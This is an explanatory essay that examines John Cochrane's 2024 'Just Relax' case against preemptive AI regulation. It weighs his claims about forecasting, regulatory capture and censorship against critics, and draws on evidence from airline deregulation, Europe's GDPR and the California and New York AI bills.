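# John Cochrane's "Just Relax" case against AI regulation and its critics

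## What Cochrane wrote and what he was answering

"AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax" is a 2024 essay in which the American economist John Cochrane argues that governments should not regulate artificial intelligence preemptively, but wait until they have seen what harm it does. Cochrane is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and an adjunct scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He also writes a blog, The Grumpy Economist, and in 2026 he criticised the economists who had signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Few critics name the 2024 essay, but many have answered its argument because other people make it too.

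### The volume and the date

The essay is one of twelve in *The Digitalist Papers*, a book by nineteen authors about AI and American democracy. Four people at Stanford led the project: Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs the university's Digital Economy Lab; the computer scientist Alex Pentland; the law professor Nathaniel Persily; and Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, who directs the Hoover Institution. According to an announcement by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, the idea came from conversations Brynjolfsson was having earlier that year about the Federalist Papers, the 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote under the pen name "Publius" to persuade Americans to ratify the Constitution. In the introduction to *The Digitalist Papers*, Brynjolfsson, Pentland and colleagues (2024) ask what such essays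 would say if somebody wrote them now. While Hamilton and his allies argued for one particular constitution, the 2024 contributors offered "an array of possible futures", as the Hoover Institution (2024) reported from the launch.

The views vary. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wants protected forums where citizens can deliberate, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, wants the US government to reorganise itself. Persily worries that panic over AI could damage democracy more than the occasional deepfake, because people may stop trusting any media. Rice told the launch audience that she preferred light regulation while the technology was young. Cochrane was therefore not alone in his scepticism, but probably few others were as blunt as he was in claiming that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy".

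The organisers had asked every contributor what AI means for democratic institutions and what strategy would lead to a good outcome. Those questions shaped Cochrane's essay, in which he argues against people who fear for democracy and social order and addresses those fears.

The book came out on 24 September 2024 with an afternoon of talks at Hoover. The organisers wrote in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024) that they wanted it in circulation before the November election. Cochrane's essay cannot date from 2023, as some descriptions say, because it quotes an article that first appeared in April 2024. A version was probably on his own blog in launch week. Two days after the launch, an economics blogger recommended the piece in *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024) and credited it to the Grumpy Economist, the name of Cochrane's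 blog. That summer Cochrane had also written a separate article about AI for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, in which he jokes about training a chatbot on his own writings. He returns to the joke in "Just Relax", where he asks an imaginary ChatGPT-5 for 4,000 words on AI regulation in the Grumpy Economist's voice.

### The argument in steps

Cochrane opposes the view that AI threatens democracy and therefore needs extensive regulation. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described such a threat in London in November 2023. She said a flood of AI-made falsehoods could leave people unable to tell fact from fiction, and called this threat "existential for democracy".

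Cochrane does not number his steps. The Substack writer chandsooran, in *Cochrane's Law*, counts six separate arguments in the essay, and four of them carry most of the weight:

1. Nobody can foresee the social and political effects of a new technology.
2. Regulators lack the information they would need, and they tend to end up serving the companies they oversee.
3. To regulate a means of communication is to censor it.
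4. Societies dealt with the harms of earlier technologies as those harms emerged.
5. Therefore governments should not regulate AI preemptively.

Cochrane's broadest claim is that nobody has ever foreseen the outcome of a new technology, from movable type to social media. He doubts that hindsight has settled much either, and asks whether the industrial revolution advanced democracy or hindered it. He mainly has social and political consequences in mind, so the claim is narrower than it first looks. Someone who can't predict how cars will change cities may still know that brakes fail.

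He also warns about the harm fear can do, citing fifteenth-century China's abandoned ocean fleet as one example, and objects to how people frame the subject. He says that asking about the dangers of AI starts a pleasant debate, but that if people are asked what endangers the economy, society and democracy, a major war, civil unrest, a deadly pandemic and several other things rank ahead of AI. He calls this framing mistake "narrow-focus bias". He gives no probabilities in this passage, so the ranking rests on his judgement. He also treats the dangers as separate, although AI might make a war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

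The claim about regulators reflects a dispute within economics. Introductory courses teach that free exchange usually serves people well but sometimes gives a worse result than is attainable, which economists call a market failure. For example, if a dye works empties its waste into a river, the buyer and seller of the cloth may both be content, but neither has to account for the harm to people downstream. A government can improve matters with a tax or a rule if it knows roughly how large the damage is and wants to reduce it. Public choice economists start by doubting that governments meet these conditions. They study how politicians, officials and lobbies respond to their own incentives, much as buyers and sellers do.

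Cochrane says that scholars of regulation gave up the textbook view half a century ago because it explains almost none of the rules that governments write. He says they found "limited information, unintended consequences, and capture" instead. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Even if he is right about the scholarship, a theory that explains existing rules badly can still correctly identify when a rule would help. But his point does show that anyone who proposes a rule should explain who will write it, what that person will know, and who will pressure them.

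Cochrane treats speech separately because he regards AI as another means of communication, like shortwave radio, text messages and samizdat, the underground writings that Soviet dissidents copied and passed around. He argues that censorship is inherently political and almost always works against social change and freedom. His main evidence is *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit whose plaintiffs accused the US government of pressing social media companies to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. He says much of that supposed misinformation turned out to be right. But the case supports his argument less than he suggests, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue and so never decided whether officials had coerced the platforms.

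Even if it were better supported, the censorship argument would cover only part of AI. It applies to a law about what a chatbot may tell a voter, but hardly to a rule about software that steers a car or controls a power grid. chandsooran, who agrees with Cochrane on nearly everything, limits the argument to systems that generate text and images.

Cochrane's remaining argument is historical. Looms, cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power all had dangerous side effects, he writes, and people dealt with them as they came, weighing costs against benefits. A summary on the blog of Solventum (2024), a health technology company, illustrates the idea with seat belts, which legislators required only after crashes had shown the need. "There has always been time to learn," Cochrane says, and he expects the same with AI. If so, a government loses little by waiting. But if AI can do grave damage faster than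 people can learn from it, his conclusion does not follow, even if he is right about foresight and regulators.

Cochrane's doubts about foresight count mainly against early rules, because they weaken once a harm is visible. His arguments about capture and censorship also apply to later rules, since a lobby can influence a rule written after an accident as easily as one written before it. At full strength, these two arguments would exclude the later regulation that Cochrane accepts. He might answer that voters can check a rule against a visible harm, whereas a vague fear lets an industry ask for almost anything. That seems plausible, but the right time for a rule would then depend on how well people understand a danger, and they sometimes understand it before it has hurt anyone.

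### What he grants and what he would do instead

Cochrane's essay is more cautious than the title "Just Relax" suggests. In his conclusion, which the legal scholar Eugene Volokh reprinted in Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he writes that AI is not perfectly safe and will bring radical changes, "most for the better but not all". He expects it to disrupt politics in ways nobody foresees, and he admits that bad actors can use uncensored communication to spread bad ideas. He accepts regulation where necessary, "once a concrete understanding of the problems has emerged".

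chandsooran restates the essay as a law that governments should wait to regulate a technology until experience has shown its full impact. That test is far stricter than Cochrane's, which requires only a concrete understanding of the particular problem. If people still can't agree on what the industrial revolution did to democracy, a government that waited to learn a technology's full impact would never regulate it.

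Cochrane makes one concession that fits poorly with the rest of his argument. While mocking Europe's fear of genetically modified maize, he says the research that did need regulating was gain-of-function work, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it more infectious or more deadly. He thinks the COVID-19 pandemic almost certainly came from an engineered virus. Scientists still dispute the origin, but if he is right, a regulator who waited for the harm would have acted only after the pandemic began, so by his own reasoning the rules should have come first. He could reply that viruses had escaped from laboratories before, so the problem was already concrete. In that case, his principle permits rules against a catastrophe that has not yet happened, as long as smaller accidents have shown the risk.

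Cochrane's alternative begins with competition. He wants the government to enforce the rule of law and remain one "of rights, not of permissions". Under such a government, developers can act without an official's approval but must answer for any damage afterwards. He also wants civil society, the media and academia, "not just federal regulatory agencies", to detect problems and help remedy them as they occur, so the agencies would keep a role. He does not explain in his conclusion how a newspaper or university would find a fault in a company's system that outsiders cannot inspect.

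### The passage from Acemoglu

As an example of the thinking he rejects, Cochrane cites Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in economics a few weeks after the book appeared. In an article that Diplomatic Courier carried in full, Acemoglu (2024) discussed "creative destruction", the idea that new technologies advance by displacing older industries. Acemoglu grants that societies that constantly resist this process stagnate, but he objects to celebrating the destruction, which he sees as a harm that good policy can sometimes reduce. He wants help for those who lose out, and he denies that AI must lead to mass job losses. He adds that social and economic relations are so complex that disrupting them can have unforeseen consequences.

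Cochrane quotes the remark about complexity together with Acemoglu's closing paragraph, in which Acemoglu calls for more attention to what innovation does to democratic institutions and for a balance between "pro-innovation public policies and democratic input". Acemoglu also warns against leaving tech entrepreneurs to safeguard those institutions. Cochrane agrees with the remark about complexity but concludes that the public oversight Acemoglu wants would be futile. If relations are complex and consequences unforeseen, he writes, then the political and regulatory machinery "is incapable of doing anything about it".

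Cochrane's objection that nobody can foresee what AI will do is strong against an agency that must decide in advance which uses of AI will hurt democracy. But little in Acemoglu's article depends on such an agency. He suggests retraining, a safety net, and public support for better kinds of innovation, modeled on subsidies for renewable energy. A safety net doesn't require anyone to predict who will need it. The objection applies more to public support for innovation, because officials who steer innovation need some idea of where it is heading. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, Cochrane also has no basis for his closing prediction that "It's going to be great".

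Cochrane's quotation from Acemoglu uses an ellipsis in place of two sentences about Facebook and other platforms. In them, Acemoglu writes that the platforms did not set out to poison public discourse but moved fast and sought forgiveness afterwards. With those sentences restored, he seems to be asking less for prediction than for an end to the habit of changing how a society communicates and dealing with the damage later. The omitted example bears directly on the disagreement, because Cochrane advises remedying problems as they occur.

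He also asks who Acemoglu means by the "we" that must pay attention, and who determines the "proper balance". The criticism is fair, because Acemoglu names no institution that would do this. Cochrane then goes further, calling the refusal to leave matters to entrepreneurs "a radical appropriation of property rights and rule of law". But retraining schemes and subsidies don't take anyone's property, unless ordinary taxation counts as taking it.

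### First readers

Volokh, a Hoover colleague of Cochrane's who also wrote an essay for the book, recommended the piece as an interesting perspective and said that he was "somewhat more worried" than Cochrane. He did not say what worried him, but his own chapter suggests an answer. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, he expects AI tools to influence elections subtly but substantially, and he objects that AI companies use guardrails to restrict what users can see and have never disclosed the scope of those guardrails. Cochrane sees a threat to free speech from government, and Volokh sees one from the companies as well. Even so, Volokh proposes only that society persuade the companies to let users decide what they want written.

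A month after the launch, an opinion columnist at The Washington Post responded more favorably to Cochrane's essay in *Regulators reflexively try to strangle disruptive tech. Now it's AI's turn* (2024). The columnist used the essay to criticize the Biden administration, quoting Harris's London speech and the president's executive order on AI, and added the American panic over comic books in 1948 to Cochrane's examples.

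## Whether anyone can foresee what a new technology will do

Cochrane claims that nobody has ever foreseen the outcome of a new technology. To draw a conclusion about AI from this history, he must also assume that people today forecast no better than their ancestors did, and that a government cannot write a useful early rule without foreseeing the outcome. He writes mostly about the history, but the assumption about rules is the easiest to dispute.

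### The record of forecasts

In the essay, Cochrane lists inventions and leaves readers to recall what people once expected of them. On a Cato Institute podcast in 2026, he named some alarms that he thinks came to nothing, including the population bomb, the exhaustion of natural resources and the fear that Twitter would rot everybody's brains. chandsooran adds Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply, and China's one-child policy, which grew out of a similar fear in the 1970s. The Chinese policy probably supports Cochrane's case best, because a government acted on a bad forecast and did great harm.

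These are all forecasts of trouble, but comforting forecasts fail too. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman recalls that Noam Chomsky told New York Times readers in March 2023 that AI was incapable of real thought, and that many serious people agreed. Whatever "real thought" means, anyone who concluded that AI would not amount to much misjudged it.

Other forecasts were partly right. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that a century of growth would bring abundance and a 15-hour working week. The Daily Economy's *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI — and Why We Shouldn’t* calls him "only half right". Incomes in rich countries rose enormously, but the short week never came. Keynes predicted the economic trend well but misjudged what people would do with it, so the forecast supports Cochrane's claim about social consequences better than his broader claim about outcomes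 of every kind.

Cochrane distrusts forecasts partly for reasons that come from finance, which he explained in the Cato Unbound essay *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011). If traders knew that a share would be worth more tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would rise until nobody could tell which way it would move next. A market that works well is therefore unpredictable. Bank runs should be unpredictable too, because depositors who knew the date of a run would withdraw their money the day before.

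This explains how experts can fail at prediction and still understand their subject, but it applies only partly to technology. Share prices are hard to predict because traders have already acted on what they know, whereas the effects of the printing press were hard to predict because nobody had seen anything like it. The bank run example also slightly weakens Cochrane's case. Economists can't predict when a run will happen, but they know that a bank is vulnerable if it makes long-term loans and lets depositors withdraw at any time, which is why governments insure deposits.

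Cochrane complains of narrow-focus bias, in which people who ask only about AI's dangers lose sight of war and pandemics. He places both ahead of AI, along with crashing populations, environmental collapse and an end to economic growth. To rank AI below all of these, he must have some idea how bad it could be, but on his own account nobody can have one. He calls the dangers of AI "vague", but they could still be large.

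The point is still sound as advice on how to divide attention. A government that holds summits on chatbots and neglects its vaccine stockpile has its priorities wrong. But even if there are worse dangers than AI, whether a particular rule is worth having depends on the harm it prevents and the burdens it imposes.

### What earlier fears cost

Cochrane's history also includes technologies that societies gave up out of fear, the oldest being the Chinese treasure fleet. In the early fifteenth century the Ming court sent the admiral Zheng He as far as Africa, with ships much larger than any in Europe. Cochrane writes that the emperors foresaw a threat to their power from merchants and banned ocean voyages in 1430. On the 2026 podcast he added that the Chinese had destroyed the ships and their designs, and said this was why he and his host were speaking English rather than Chinese.

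Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, traces the end of the voyages to a fight over money. The emperor and his government shared the treasuries that funded the fleets, but palace eunuchs kept the proceeds for the emperor, so the officials paid for the voyages and got almost nothing back. The court restarted the voyages in 1430, the year Cochrane gives for the ban, just after the death of a minister who had strongly opposed them. The voyages stopped for good after 1435, when an eight-year-old inherited the throne and the officials took control. They had the seagoing ships demolished or converted into boats that could not sail the deep sea.

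Other historians put more weight on the cost of the voyages or on the Mongol threat in the north. A Macmillan history textbook mentions complaints about expense and modest returns, and adds that the fleets followed established routes for diplomatic purposes.

Merchants benefited when the state fleets stopped sailing. The court had enforced a ban on private voyages, partly to protect its own monopoly, but coastal officials then began to relax it and smuggling flourished. The central government tried to tighten the ban again after outbreaks of piracy, but legalised private overseas trade in 1567.

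The episode shows that a government can throw away a capability through infighting, which fits public choice economics. It is poor evidence about preemptive regulation, because the officials were protecting their budget, not guarding against harm the ships might do. Cochrane's remark about speaking English is also the kind of long-range verdict he doubts anyone can reach, even with hindsight.

Genetically modified crops fit his argument better. European governments restricted them before anyone had found harm, and major scientific reviews have since found no evidence that the approved crops are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. But Cochrane overstates the restrictions when he says Europe has "essentially banned" modified foods. Europe imports large quantities of modified soya as animal feed, and Spanish farmers grow a modified maize.

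He also says that rice enriched with vitamin A "has saved the eyesight of millions". It cannot have done so by 2024, because the Philippines, the first country to approve the rice for commercial growing, did so only in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in April 2024. The actual history may support his case better, since children who might have benefited went without the rice. But regulation caused only some of the delay, because the first version of the rice, announced in 2000, contained too little vitamin A.

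The crops therefore show that a precaution can harm people whom nobody counts, but not that regulators could have known at the outset that the fears were unfounded, since some of the evidence of safety comes from tests that regulators required.

Cochrane says that regulators stifled the nuclear power industry in the 1970s over small radiation exposures and so made climate change worse. He may be right about the harm, since utilities burned coal and gas in place of the reactors they did not build. But the governments regulating nuclear power already had experience of it. Commercial reactors had been running since the 1950s, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023, after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

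Cochrane counts nuclear power among the technologies whose dangers people handled sensibly as they appeared, but he also says that governments regulated it badly. These claims are hard to reconcile. If governments with decades of experience regulated nuclear power as badly as he says, waiting does not protect a technology from bad rules.

He also chose these cases because the fear proved costly, so they cannot tell a reader how often such fears are mistaken.

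### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Even if nobody can foresee what AI will do, it does not follow that anyone should relax. The economist Tyler Cowen made an argument much like Cochrane's on his blog Marginal Revolution in 2023. He wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can foresee the future of AI either, so "we should take the plunge". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy he named is inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea how this will go". Alexander was answering Cowen on the risk of human extinction, a year before Cochrane's essay, but his objection also applies to Cochrane's step from unpredictability to "Just Relax".

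Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and few people would find that uncertainty reassuring. He then tries to repair Cowen's inference by suggesting that perhaps new inventions have a good record, since a hundred major ones have appeared since the beginning of agriculture and none has killed everybody. But he replies that one could just as easily count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species has arisen and wiped out its predecessor. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, which Cowen had not given.

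Extinction can't be given a one in a hundred chance just because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes, since anyone could lower the estimate by thinking up more harmless reasons for the starship's visit. People also can't assume there is no danger until someone proves there is. Alexander recalls that early in 2020, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans, when nobody had yet done a study.

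His positive advice is weaker. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. But "the aliens are hostile", "the aliens are dead" and "the aliens are missionaries" can't each be 50% likely. He could drop the number without losing much, since he only needs to show that ignorance is no reason to assume safety.

Cowen also observed that destruction is easier to describe than the many small adjustments a society makes to cope, so people who argue about AI for long enough may talk themselves into pessimism. Alexander hardly addresses this point. It is a good reason to distrust vivid stories of disaster, but not to expect things to go well.

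People can also be too quick to treat uncertainty as a reason to act. Anton Korinek, an economist who helped organise the 2026 statement "We Must Act Now", said that "we are driving in the fog" and took this as a reason to act, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, was reminded of the politician's fallacy: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. He wanted to know what the actions were. Uncertainty about a danger is a reason to act only if we know which action would reduce it.

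Cochrane's best defence starts from the difficulty of foreseeing what a technology will do, and it doesn't require optimism about AI. Even if AI will turn out badly, an early rule is worthless if the people who write it can't tell which rules would make things better. Cochrane only has to maintain that such rules would not improve the future on average. If so, governments should wait, because rules impose burdens even when they achieve nothing.

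Bronwyn Howell, a scholar of regulation, supports this view in an interview with the American Enterprise Institute. She says precaution presumes that people know which harms to look for. They roughly do with a new medicine, because the people at risk are those who take it and scientists have already tested a range of doses, but they may not with AI. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson similarly argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that lawmakers who move early have to guess the pace and path of innovation. He would rely on general laws against fraud and injury, which judges can apply to a new device without having predicted it.

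This defence is strong against any plan to manage AI's effect on democracy as a whole, but weaker against a duty to report accidents, which requires almost no foresight and helps officials gain some. It also doesn't support the advice to relax, because if the outcome is unknown and regulators are helpless, people have as much reason to be frightened as calm.

Cochrane's "It's going to be great" is a forecast, and he could defend it only from the history of technology. On the podcast he said it was useful to remember how the last 500 technical innovations had gone. Past inventions are reasonable evidence about AI's broad effect, but then other people can also use them to predict its harms.

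In 2011 Cochrane gave more careful advice. The Capital Spectator's *Risk Management & Uncertainty* quotes him as writing that because uncertainty will always remain, "risk management rather than forecasting is much wiser". He recommended listing possible events and having a contingency plan for each. He was not discussing AI, and he might say that companies and households should make such plans for themselves. Still, people draw up contingency plans before the event, and in 2026 he told governments to wait and see.

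### Forecasting a single hazard

The 2011 advice works because naming a danger is much easier than predicting the future. An UnHerd columnist made this distinction in spring 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In January, the British government could have known that a pandemic might come, but not that the country would have 16,060 confirmed deaths by 19 April. Even someone 90% sure that a pandemic would not come was accepting a 10% chance that it would, and people refuse to play Russian roulette even though the chance of surviving a turn is 83%.

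Some people did give a warning in time. Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote early in 2020, when Covid had killed fewer people than the flu, that there was "far too much uncertainty" to tell people they had nothing to worry about. She thought the death toll might reach the tens of thousands. That estimate was far too low, as Zucker points out, but her warning was right, and anyone who had acted on it would have been better prepared.

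Inventors have issued similar warnings about their own inventions. When Alexander Fleming accepted the Nobel prize for penicillin in 1945, he said that patients who took too little of it could breed resistant microbes. Scientists had already produced such resistance in the laboratory. Fleming knew one way the drug could fail, and doctors could have acted on that without his foreseeing what antibiotics would do to surgery, farming or life expectancy.

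The fear of deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, shows what happens when people try to predict more than the mechanism. By 2019, legal scholars were writing about the danger deepfakes posed to democracy, and Kamala Harris's London speech came just before a year of elections around the world. Jackson and Woolley (2025) recall in *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy* that observers worldwide braced for generative AI's effect on those elections.

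The narrow part of the forecast came true in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election that year, so the broad part did not come true as predicted. An effect too small or too slow to show up in an election result is still possible.

Jackson and Woolley now want attention to move to longer-term risks, such as AI replacing political communication between citizens and their representatives, and wealth and power becoming more concentrated. Cochrane would probably say they are replacing a failed alarm with a new one. He would have some reason to, because these are again predictions about whole societies, and his scepticism about such predictions is well placed. It has much less force against the claim that a cloned voice will fool a voter or a bank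 clerk.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from unsealed roads.

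Cochrane could have cited the royal commission himself, because he agrees with Collingridge that people know too little about a technology at the start. But he leaves out the difficulty of changing it later, and assumes that a society can easily fix a problem once it has learned of it. By contrast, the political theorist Langdon Winner, as Butterick reports in *Extinction-level capitalism*, thought the best opportunity to choose wisely comes before a technology is in wide use, because people later put money into it and form habits around it. For example, companies have built their businesses on social media and billions of people keep up friendships there, so a legislature that disliked the design of these platforms would find it much harder to change now than in 2005. Delay can therefore make a harm harder to fix even if the harm is still reversible.

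Collingridge thought forecasting hopeless for much the same reasons as Cochrane, and recommended choosing technologies, and ways of introducing them, that people could easily correct once they discovered a mistake. In their essay *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, start from a similar dilemma, in which too much regulation could forfeit the benefits of AI and too little could be disastrous for public safety.

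Cochrane's allies reply that rules, too, become hard to change. Dickinson says American agencies must go through so many procedures to change a regulation that they often leave an outdated one in place, and he warns that a premature rule can lock in an early design for years. A legislature could reduce that danger by giving an early rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless lawmakers vote to keep it after seeing the technology in use.

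## Whether regulators would protect the public or the established companies

An expiry date on a rule helps only if legislators are willing to let the rule lapse. Cochrane would doubt that they are, because by then some companies would be profiting from the rule and lobbying to keep it. This objection would hold even if regulators understood AI perfectly and could foresee how it will develop, because they could still serve the companies they oversee.

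### How an industry acquires a regulator

Cochrane takes the theory largely from the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A company can ask the state for cash, limits on new competitors, fixed prices, or help against substitutes, such as margarine for butter producers. Cash is often the worst choice because it attracts new firms that claim a share, while limits on entry keep the gains with existing firms.

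Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which he said raised what Americans paid for oil by at least $5 billion a year. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, that was about $25 each, too little for most people to study oil policy or change their vote. The oil companies had enough at stake to campaign for the quota, and they could offer politicians votes and money or, more discreetly, send business to a congressman's law firm.

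Stigler wrote mainly about politicians. Cochrane adds the "revolving door", through which officials take jobs in the industry they regulated, and officials' need for information from that industry. He said on the Cato Institute podcast that bankers know more about banking than the government does, so they explain why a rule is necessary, and the rule ends up helping the banks. An AI regulator would probably depend on AI companies for information at least as much, since they hold the models and employ many of the people who understand them.

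Capture theory is stronger than Stigler's evidence for it. He found that American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways ran shorter routes and so competed with trucks more directly. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long rail routes may have fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so officials trying to protect the public could have set the same limits. Legislators also passed many environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. Capture is a common danger, but we can't infer from that what a particular regulator will do.

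### What happened to the airlines

Cochrane's main evidence is the deregulation of telephones, airlines, broadcasting and trucking, which he dates to the 1970s. He says deregulation proved the warnings about safety and consumer harm wrong, and showed that regulation had stifled competition.

The airlines fit the second half of this claim well. From 1938 a federal agency, later called the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge. According to GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the number of major airlines fell from 16 to 10 by 1974, although 79 newcomers had applied to start services. Borenstein and Rose explain in *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (2013) that an established airline that wanted to join a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. The Board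 had no power over flights within California, where in 1965 one airline charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The cheapest ticket from Boston to Washington, a route 59 miles longer, cost $24.65.

Congress voted in 1978 to phase out control of airline fares and routes. GAO found that the median round-trip fare, adjusted for inflation, fell from $414 in 1980 to $256 in 2005, while the average number of competitors on a route rose from 2.2 to 3.5. Fares on the shortest trips fell only 13%.

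Deregulation doesn't explain all of this, because fares were already falling. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the real price per mile fell by 2.1% a year in the decade before 1978 and by 2.0% a year in the decade after. They also compare actual fares with the Board's old pricing formula, which the government has kept up to date. In 2011 passengers paid 26% less than they would have under the formula, a saving of about $31 billion. But the formula assumes that planes fly 55% full. By 2011 they were 83% full, and adjusting for this eliminates the saving.

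That adjustment is probably too generous to regulation. Regulated airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights, and by the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full. Deregulation most likely helped passengers, though nobody can say precisely how much.

Trucking supports Cochrane too. Stigler noted that the number of licensed interstate carriers shrank for decades while freight grew, even though more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year. After Congress relaxed the rules in 1980, the number of carriers more than doubled within a decade. Telephones fit his argument less well, because competition owed much to a government antitrust case. The settlement broke up AT&T in 1984 and obliged local telephone companies to give its long-distance rivals equal connections.

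None of this is evidence against safety rules. Flying became cheaper after the government gave up control of fares and routes, but the government never deregulated aviation safety. The history is more relevant to prior approval, which would require a regulator to judge a model safe before its release and so would also control which companies could enter the market.

Deregulation is also hard to reconcile with the theory that Cochrane uses it to support. If industries reliably control their regulators, Congress should not have been able to deregulate the airlines over the objections of many of them. Carrigan and Coglianese count this among the events that are hard to explain with Stigler's account.

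### Why an AI company might want rules

Cochrane's 2024 essay says large technology companies are already using fears about safety "to squash open source and startups". Open-source developers publish their models so that anyone can run and alter them, which makes it hard to charge much for a similar product. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had its own money at stake because it invests in startups, made a related complaint in an op-ed on its website, a16z. The US government had announced an AI safety board in April 2024, and none of the board's 22 members represented a startup.

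The suspicion that regulation would protect established companies had some basis. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models. Licensing would directly control which new companies could compete with established ones in building those models.

Cochrane explained the motive more fully in 2026, when the podcast host asked why employees of AI companies had signed the economists' statement. Building a model costs an enormous amount up front, but serving each additional customer costs little. Cochrane imagines a company that has put $100 billion into a model with a "half-life of about six months". If an imitator can build on the same ideas cheaply, competition may drive the price down before the company recovers its money, so the company wants the government to keep imitators out.

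This motive is plausible, but because models lose value quickly, a prior-approval rule would also be expensive for the company that asks for it. If a finished model loses half its earning power every six months, waiting three months for approval costs the owner about 29% of what the model would have earned. The company would gain only if the rule held back its imitators enough to make up for that loss.

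Rules can also favour big firms without anyone intending it. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $2 million a year on tests, lawyers and records. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for a startup with revenue of $10 million, perhaps the salaries of ten engineers. The large company might oppose the law and still gain an advantage over the startup. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that drug approval and the American banking rules of 2010 burden small firms more heavily, even if they benefit the public on balance.

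Economists call this protection of established firms entrenchment, and it depends heavily on how legislators write the rule. If they exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, the startup in the example pays nothing. The biggest firms don't always benefit most from politics, either. Stigler found that under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had votes too.

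Cochrane himself gives another reason to expect less entrenchment. He suggests elsewhere in the podcast that AI could automate a company's legal and compliance work, letting small firms compete with large ones. If he is right, the $2 million in the example should shrink.

### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on whether regulation entrenches established companies in a comparable industry comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration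 in the vendor market rose by 17%.

The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, finds the increase in concentration mainly among vendors that use personal data, as one would expect from a privacy law. MediaPost reported that advertising vendors lost the most, falling from an average of 4.35 per website to 3.29, and that the overall drop in vendor use was temporary. The research review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) names Facebook and Google as the main beneficiaries. It also describes interviews with 15 British startups, whose efforts to comply were often misdirected.

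Other evidence is weaker. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in how tracking was distributed among mobile apps in the UK Google Play store. The total costs also look modest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites estimates that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%, and that companies cut their data storage by 26% while their production costs rose by no more than 0.6%. It concludes that small firms bore a disproportionate share of the burden, and recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

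Exempting small companies might not be enough, though. In the GDPR study, websites dropped the smaller vendors, perhaps because they trusted well-known companies to keep them out of trouble. A hospital choosing an AI system might likewise prefer a supplier whose safety tests the government has seen, even if the law lets a startup skip those tests.

### Who opposed the American bills

American state legislators set thresholds to address the objection that regulation would entrench established companies. California's SB 1047 would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, with a $10 million threshold for those who substantially modified such a model. It would have required safety plans and outside audits, but not official approval before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because the thresholds that protected startups also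 excluded smaller models, which he said might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Its main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of such models have lighter reporting duties. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing amendments that replaced the computing-cost threshold with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

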